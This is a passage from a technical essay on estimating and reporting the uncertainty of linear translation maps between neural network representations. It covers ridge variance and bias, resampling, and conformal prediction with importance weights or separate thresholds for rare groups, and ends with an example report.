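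| New state | Variance without weights | Variance with importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, at (1, 0.1) | 0.0010σ² | 0.0025σ² |
| Rare, at (1, 1) | 0.0030σ² | 0.052σ² |

Importance weights multiply the variance by 2.4 at the typical state and by 17 at the rare one. Nearly all of the increase at the rare state comes from the coefficient of the second number. Typical anchors barely vary in that number, so estimating the coefficient from them gives about 100 times the variance of estimating it from the rare anchors. But each typical anchor has 99 times the weight of a rare one, so the fit relies on the two groups about equally for that coefficient.

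If typical anchors did not vary along the second number at all, importance weights would not affect its coefficient, because all the anchors with any information about it would have the same weight. The variance would be 0.002σ² with or without the weights.

### What the variance leaves out

With a ridge penalty, the variance can be a badly misleading measure of error. In the case where only rare anchors vary along the second number, a penalty of 50 gives a variance of 0.0017σ² without weights and 0.00006σ² with importance weights, so the weighted map looks about 30 times as precise. But the weighted fit keeps only 17% of the true coefficient, as in the earlier ridge example. If the coefficient and the noise variance are both 1, its squared bias is 0.69, more than 10,000 times its variance.

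The engineer cannot simply add the bias, because it depends on the true coefficients. For this reason, *Optimal Bias-Correction and Valid Inference in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (2024) calls it fundamentally challenging to construct confidence or prediction intervals from a ridge fit. In this example, using the fitted coefficient in place of the true one would give a bias of 0.14 instead of 0.83.

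The formula also assumes one linear map is correct for all states. In the constructed set, with a noise variance of 1, the importance-weighted slope differs from the correct slope for rare states by 22 standard errors.

Unequal noise is easier to handle. As in the spacecraft formula, each anchor's noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ multiplies its squared weight in the middle of the expression. The result still describes only the uncertainty of the map. The true target state also differs from a perfect prediction by its own noise, so a range for that state has to include the noise variance of its group.

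Noise in the source states can also bias the fitted map. Cohen and Ober (2013), in *Analysis of Point Based Image Registration Errors*, align microscope images using bright beads whose positions are uncertain in both images. Ordinary least squares then fails to approach the true map even with unlimited beads, so they use a method that accounts for the errors in both images. This bias matters less for translation maps, because the engineer wants the best prediction from the state the source network produced, not a map between noise-free states. Least squares is suitable for that if the anchors resemble the inputs in use.

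### Resampling anchors within each group

An engineer can also estimate the uncertainty by refitting the map many times. Franaszek and Cheok (2016), in *Optimization of Registration Performance Metrics*, did this with instruments that locate points for industrial robots. They measured each point 200 times, fitted a map to each round of measurements and recorded how much the results varied. Repeated runs of a network on the same input usually don't vary, so the engineer can resample the anchors instead.

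With 500 typical and 500 rare anchors, the engineer draws 500 from each group at random with replacement, refits the map with the original weights, and translates the state of interest. After several hundred rounds, the spread of the translations estimates the map's uncertainty at that state. Drawing from each group separately keeps the number of rare anchors fixed, as it was when the engineer collected them. If there were only ten rare anchors among 1,000 and the engineer drew from the whole set, some rounds would contain five rare anchors and others fifteen, which would inflate the spread.

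Resampling needs no estimate of $\sigma^2$, and it accounts for differences in noise between and within the groups. If the engineer chooses the penalty again in each round, the spread also includes the uncertainty of that choice, as long as all copies of an anchor stay on the same side of any split between fitting and testing. The spread does not reveal misfit or shrinkage bias, because every refit has about the same bias as the original fit.

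Resampling can also fail when anchors are scarce. A round of 1,000 draws from the original 1,000 anchors contains only about 632 different ones. That is too few to determine a linear map with 768 coefficients per output coordinate, although the original 1,000 were enough. A ridge penalty makes the refits possible, but they depend on the penalty more than the original fit did. With ten rare anchors, resampling can only draw those ten again, so it gives no information about kinds of rare state that are missing from them.

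### Bone is nearly rigid

The surgical theory works well because a skull hardly changes shape between the scan and the operation. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) points out that, with markers implanted in bone, the error depends almost entirely on how accurately people and instruments locate the markers. Engineers can therefore measure it on a dummy or on earlier patients and apply the result to the next patient. The error of a translation map also depends on how the two networks represent their inputs, so an error measured on one pair of networks may not hold for another.

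Soft tissue is a closer comparison. According to *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?* (2019), commercial systems for neurosurgery usually offer only rigid maps, partly because the error of a flexible map is harder to predict and check. The paper tested one method that estimates the uncertainty of a flexible map at each point. On clinical data, the estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with the actual errors.

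Before relying on rigidity, Franaszek and Cheok tested whether the distance between two points was the same whichever instrument measured it. The same test on pairs of anchors shows whether an orthogonal map could fit. If distances agree within the typical group but not between typical and rare anchors, no single rotation and shift will map both groups correctly.

Linear maps also need anchors spread in more directions than rigid maps need. Fitzpatrick shows that under a rigid map, four markers at the corners of a square predict targets at least as well as four at the corners of a tetrahedron with sides of the same length, even though the square is flat. Fixing a rigid map within a plane also fixes it in the perpendicular direction. A linear map can stretch that direction by any amount, so anchors in a plane don't determine the map there.

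An engineer can test the map by running both networks on rare inputs left out of the fit and comparing the translated states with the true ones, whereas a surgeon cannot put a marker in the tumour to test the map. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, a 2026 study of spinal navigation, used five markers for the fit and three separate points to measure the target error. For a translation map, the errors on held-out rare anchors include the misfit and the shrinkage bias that the variance formula misses.

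## Galaxy surveys: reporting a translated state with a region around it

Errors on held-out anchors show how well a map performs on average, but someone using a single translated state also wants to know how far off that state might be. Astronomers face this problem when they compare surveys, because telescopes record the same galaxy at different depths, resolutions and wavelengths. *Do Astronomical Foundation Models Know When They Will Fail?* (2026) fits translation maps between surveys and puts a region around each translated state, sized to contain the true state at a chosen rate.

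The anchors are galaxies that two surveys have both observed. The study uses three pairs of surveys:

- images from the Legacy Survey to sharper images from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), with about 100,000 galaxies for fitting
- HSC images to images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), with about 1,500
- spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength, to HSC images, with about 2,000.

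The researchers computed image states with 16 pretrained networks. Three of them, the AstroPT networks, were trained on galaxy images, and the rest are general-purpose image models. They used one other network for the spectra. They scaled every state to length one and fitted each map in three ways. Ridge regression and k-nearest neighbours, which averages the target states of the training galaxies with the most similar source states, did about equally well. Support-vector regression, a more flexible method, had larger average errors throughout. The table shows the mean distance between translated and true states for some of the ridge maps.

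| Network | Legacy to HSC | HSC to JWST | SDSS to HSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroPT-850M | 0.111 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| I-JEPA giant | 0.188 | 0.371 | 0.288 |
| DINOv2 giant | 0.195 | 0.459 | 0.263 |
| ViT-Huge | 0.206 | 0.287 | 0.292 |
| ConvNeXt base | 0.330 | 0.474 | 0.434 |

(The paper defines the error as this distance divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. For states of length one with hundreds of dimensions, that could hardly exceed 0.1, so the published figures must be undivided distances.)

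### From held-out errors to a region

The regions come from a method called split conformal prediction, which has four steps.

1. Set aside $n$ anchors as a calibration set and fit the map on the others.
2. Translate the source state of each calibration anchor and measure the error $r_i = \lVert y_i - T(x_i)\rVert$.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil \gamma(n+1) \rceil$, where $\gamma$ is the coverage the engineer wants and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $R$.
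4. For a new input, report the translated state and a ball of radius $R$ around it.

With 999 calibration anchors and a target of 90%, $R$ is the 900th smallest error. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration anchors, its error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. So its error is no larger than $R$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $\gamma$.

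This argument holds even if the map is wrong or the errors aren't normally distributed, so the region also allows for misfit and shrinkage bias.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. The true coverage of a 90% region then has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, compared with about three with 100 points.

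Coverage on separate test data was close to the targets of 80%, 90% and 95% for all three pairs of galaxy surveys. The size of the regions varied much more. For translation from HSC to JWST, the 90th percentile of the error, which is roughly the radius of a 90% region, was 0.25 for AstroPT-850M and 0.65 for DINOv2 giant.

A ball extends equally far in every direction, which is wasteful if only one direction matters. For a safety monitor moved between models, an engineer can apply the same four steps to errors in the probe's score, ranking the calibration anchors by how far their scores fall short.

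### Good coverage from a map that has learned almost nothing

The researchers also compared each map's errors with the errors from randomly paired galaxies. For SDSS spectra, no ridge map did significantly better than random pairing. Coverage was still close to the target, because calibration makes the radius large enough however bad the map is.

AstroPT had the smallest errors even here. When a map has learned almost nothing, its error mostly depends on how spread out the target states are, so AstroPT's states probably lie closer together than those of the other networks. That would also make its errors smaller on the other pairs of surveys. Dividing each network's error from Legacy to HSC by its error from SDSS to HSC roughly corrects for this, since both sets of targets are HSC states (though of different galaxies). By this measure, the Legacy maps removed about 51% of the squared error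 for AstroPT-850M, 57% for I-JEPA giant and 42% for ConvNeXt base. AstroPT's advantage in the table therefore probably comes largely from the smaller spread of its states.

An engineer can avoid this confusion by reporting the real map's error alongside the error of a trivial map that always returns the average target state.

### Predicting which translations will fail

A single radius is too large for easy galaxies and too small for hard ones. To adjust it for each galaxy, the researchers trained a second ridge model, on data not used to fit the map, to predict the size of the translation error from the source state alone. They divided each calibration error by its predicted size, found the threshold for these ratios, and multiplied that threshold by each new galaxy's predicted error to get its radius.

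This helped when the predictions were informative. From Legacy to HSC, the correlation between predicted and actual error was between 0.25 and 0.42 for every network tested. Among the quarter of galaxies with the highest predicted error, coverage at a target of 90% rose from 86.3% to 90.5% for AstroPT-850M and from 84.3% to 90.4% for the smaller AstroPT-95M. From HSC to JWST, the correlation was 0.42 for ViT-Huge, and its coverage in the hardest quarter rose by about 13 points. For the smallest DINOv2 network, the correlation was −0.06. From SDSS to HSC, the correlations were all close to zero. The regions still grew for galaxies predicted to be harder, but their coverage did not consistently improve.

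Some galaxies had large errors even though the model had predicted small ones. The researchers compared these silent failures with matched galaxies that translated well and found no significant difference in brightness, apparent size or distance to the nearest neighbour, so a simple filter on such properties would not have caught them. Blurring the HSC images to match the sharpness of the Legacy Survey did not account for all the failures.

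Different networks also failed on different galaxies. For pairs of AstroPT networks, 61–68% of the galaxies that fell outside the 90% region for either network did so for both, but the share was much lower between most families. Comparing translations from two unrelated networks might therefore expose some silent failures, though the study does not test this.

### What 90% coverage can hide

Coverage is an average over inputs, so rare states hardly affect it. If rare states make up 1% of use, a region that contains 90.9% of typical states and no rare ones has 90% coverage. Coverage can reach 99% even if the region misses every rare state.

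Oversampling the calibration set changes the problem but does not remove it. Suppose half the calibration anchors are rare, their errors are larger than nearly all the typical ones, and the engineer uses no weights. The largest 10% of the errors then all belong to rare anchors, so the region covers 100% of typical states and 80% of rare ones. Coverage in use is 99.8% because the region is much wider than necessary for typical states, but it is still too small for rare ones.

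The constructed set with slopes of 1 and 2 behaves this way. Suppose the engineer counts a rare error as ten times as bad as a typical one, so the fitted slope is 1.09. Let $x$ be normally distributed around zero in both groups, and let the noise be normal with a variance of 0.01. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.14 for typical states and 0.91 for rare ones. The table compares three ways to calibrate a 90% region for this map, each using a large calibration set.

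| Calibration | Radius for typical states | Radius for rare states | Typical states covered | Rare states covered | Coverage in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.17 | 1.17 | 100% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Importance weights | 0.23 | 0.23 | 91% | 20% | 90% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.22 | 1.50 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

### Importance-weighted calibration

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the weighted version. Each calibration error gets its anchor's importance weight, and an infinite error gets the new input's weight, which corresponds to the extra 1 in $n+1$. The radius is the smallest value for which the errors at or below it carry at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the total weight. This guarantees the chosen coverage on average over inputs in use, if the weights are correct and the relation between source and target states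 has not changed.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. They fitted a linear regression, aimed for 90% coverage, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal regions covered 90.2% of test points from the same distribution, but only 82.2% when the researchers shifted the mix of test points. Using the correct weights raised coverage to 90.8%.

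They also describe a case very close to oversampled anchors. One hospital calibrates predictions for a second hospital, knowing only what fraction of the second hospital's patients belong to each of two groups. If the patients within each group are alike across the two hospitals, the group fractions alone determine the weights. An engineer who knows the deployment share $p$ and the anchor share $q$ is in the same position.

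Weighting also makes coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. Tibshirani and colleagues found almost exactly the same variation with an unweighted calibration set cut down to the effective sample size. Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that in large samples the scale of this variation depends on the mean squared weight, not on the largest weight. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, the effective number of calibration anchors falls by about half, as it does for fitting anchors.

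The more serious drawback is that importance weights reduce the coverage of rare states, from 80% to 20% in the constructed set. The method still achieves average coverage in use, which is all it guarantees. But an engineer who applies it to an oversampled set to protect rare states will leave them less protected.

Errors in the weights have little effect here. In the constructed set, changing $p$ from 0.5% to 2% moves the radius only from 0.226 to 0.233, because rare states have so little influence on it. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) notes that finite-sample guarantees usually assume known weights, and builds wider regions that allow for a range of plausible weights.

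Weights estimated from the states themselves are much less reliable. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested several estimates on molecules unlike those in the calibration set. On a dataset about blocking HIV, coverage missed its target by 18 percentage points on average without weights and by 30 with weights from a logistic classifier. Their own method, which limits the size of the weights, reduced the gap to 9 points. A version that also made no predictions for the half of the test molecules that matched the calibration data worst reduced it to about 1 point, but that coverage applies only to the other half.

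### A threshold for each group

The engineer can instead run the four steps separately on typical and rare calibration anchors. Each group then gets its own radius and guarantee. No step mixes the groups, so the anchor share $q$ no longer matters and the engineer doesn't need to know $p$. The rare calibration anchors must still be representative of the rare inputs in use.

The regions for rare states may be very wide. In the constructed set their radius is 1.50, nearly seven times the typical radius. This width accurately reflects how badly the map fits rare states, which importance-weighted calibration would have hidden.

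The engineer also has to decide which radius to use for each new input. Suppose a detector misses 5% of rare states, and the engineer uses the rare radius, calibrated for 95% coverage, for every input the detector flags. In the worst case, the missed states and the states outside the radius don't overlap, so at least 90% of rare states are both flagged and covered.

Separate thresholds require groups that don't overlap, as *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) notes. If an input can belong to several rare groups at once, an engineer can calibrate each group separately and report the union of the regions. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that this keeps the guarantee for every group, though the regions may be larger than necessary. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also handles overlapping groups, and inputs that belong to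 a group only with some probability.

Scaling by predicted difficulty gives a weaker guarantee than separate thresholds, because its guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If the difficulty model predicted each group's typical error exactly, coverage on the constructed set would be 90% in both groups. With an uninformative model and importance weights, coverage for rare states would stay at about 20%. An engineer can combine the two methods by scaling the errors by predicted difficulty and then finding a threshold for each group, which keeps the guarantee for rare states and lets the radius vary among them.

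### How many rare anchors a region needs

A separate threshold requires enough rare anchors. For 95% coverage with $n$ rare anchors, the threshold is the $\lceil 0.95(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest error, which exists only if $n$ is at least 19. With 18 anchors, the threshold would be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, so the region has to be infinite. For 99% coverage, the minimum is 99 anchors.

Aldirawi and Guo show that, with 18 calibration pairs, no rule can guarantee 95% coverage with a finite region if it uses only the group's own errors, ignores their order and assumes nothing about their distribution. Suppose that one of 19 rare pairs has an enormous error, and that 18 of the pairs form the calibration set while the other is the new input. The pair with the enormous error is the new input with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. When it is, the calibration set contains no sign of that error, and any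 finite radius derived from the other 18 errors could be too small. A method that also uses information from typical anchors might need fewer rare pairs, but it has to assume that the groups are related.

The minimum of 19 anchors is also a poor target, because the radius is then the largest of the 19 errors and there is a 14% chance that the region covers less than 90% of rare states. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure of reaching the chosen coverage needs about three times as many anchors. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) raises the same objection to conformal regions built from any small calibration set and proposes a modified guarantee for them.

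| Coverage of rare states | Fewest rare calibration anchors for a finite region | Fewest for 95% confidence in that coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

(Rounding up also makes regions for small groups slightly too wide on average. The smallest group in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) has 32 calibration cases, so a 90% region uses the 30th smallest error and has an expected coverage of 30/33, or 90.9%.)

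These anchors are in addition to the ones used for fitting. Weights cannot make up for a shortage of anchors because they add no new errors to rank. Oversampling is therefore worthwhile even if the engineer then fits the map with full importance weights.

### When the group or the mix is unknown

Sometimes nobody knows which group an input belongs to, or how common each group will be in use. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability $\pi_g$ that an input belongs to group $g$. For each input they use the smallest radius $R$ with

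$$\sum_g \pi_g\, \frac{m_g(R)}{n_g+1} \ge \gamma ,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of calibration errors in group $g$ and $m_g(R)$ is how many of them are no larger than $R$.

When the classifier is certain, the radius is the group's own threshold. When it gives every input a 1% chance of being rare, the radius is nearly the same as the importance-weighted radius. In the constructed set, an input equally likely to be typical or rare would get a radius of 1.17, the same as unweighted calibration gives on the half-and-half set. The guarantee depends on how well the classifier's probabilities match the true ones.

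Wang and colleagues divided a large image collection into 26 groups and tested 100 different mixtures of them, aiming for 95% coverage. Ordinary calibration fell below 95% on some mixtures. Applying the hardest group's threshold to every input always met the target, but coverage was far too high. The classifier-based thresholds stayed close to 95% on all the mixtures. A related version needs no group labels and instead weights calibration examples by their similarity to the new input. It also detected a language model's false answers more consistently across mixtures of trivia and mathematics questions.

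### Moving a calibration between input spaces

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) uses a translation map to move the calibration itself. Suppose a hospital replaces a scanner and has labelled images only from the old one. It can fit a map using unlabelled pairs of images from both scanners, translate the labelled images into the new format, and calibrate the new classifier on these translations. The classifier then returns a set of labels that should contain the right one, for example, 90% of the time.

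The weak point is that translated images differ from real ones, and the hospital has no labels for the real ones. Doula proves that any method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible relation between images and labels, without using target labels, must in the worst case return sets that contain on average at least 90% of all possible labels.

Doula therefore assumes that a mismatch which affects coverage also shows up in the classifier's confidence. It compares the distributions of confidence on translated and real inputs, adds a margin for sampling error to the largest gap, and subtracts the result from the permitted miss rate. Calibration on translated inputs alone fell more than one point short in 11 of 328 settings. In those 11, coverage averaged 87.9%, compared with 89.9% for calibration with real target labels. The correction restored coverage in all 11, raising the average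 to 97.8%, but made the sets 1.8 times as large.

Doula's guarantees cover all inputs together, and the check could easily miss a failure on rare ones. If the map translates typical inputs perfectly and fails only on the 1% that are rare, the gap between the two distributions can't exceed 0.01, but the sampling margin alone is about 0.03 with 10,000 inputs of each kind and 95% confidence. An engineer who wants to protect rare states has to compare the distributions on rare inputs separately.

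### An example report

The report below describes the constructed map with a slope of 1.09. The engineer used 300 anchors from each group for fitting, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. The errors and coverage are the values expected on average.

| | Typical | Rare | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs in use | 99% | 1% | |
| Share of anchors | 50% | 50% | |
| Assumed harm of an error | 1 | 10 | |
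| Weight of each fitting anchor | 1.82 | 0.18 | |
| Share of total weight | 91% | 9% | |
| Effective sample size for fitting | | | 360 of 600 |
| Mean squared error | 0.018 | 0.83 | 0.027 in use |
| Mean squared error of always returning the group's average target state | 1.01 | 4.01 | 1.04 in use |
| Radius of the 95% region | 0.27 | 1.79 | |
| Coverage on test anchors | 95%, ± 3 points | 95%, ± 3 points | 95% in use |

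The ± 3 points is one standard deviation and includes the chance variation in both the calibration and the test anchors.

Suppose the classifier that receives the translated states can tolerate an error of up to 1. The report should then tell users not to rely on the map in these cases:

- **Inputs that the detector flags as rare.** Their radius of 1.79 is too large, so the engineer should run the target system on them directly. If the detector catches 95% of rare inputs and wrongly flags 1% of typical ones, this affects about 2% of all inputs.
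- **Inputs whose source states lie outside the range of the calibration anchors.** No held-out error shows how the map behaves there.
- **Kinds of rare input with fewer than 19 calibration anchors of their own.** The radius for rare states as a whole may be much too small for one particular kind.

The report should also mention the 5% of rare inputs that the detector misses. They get the typical radius of 0.27, which contains the true state only about 23% of the time. If running the target system on flagged inputs takes too much compute, the engineer can fit a separate slope to the rare anchors, which would reduce the radius for rare inputs from 1.79 to about 0.20.
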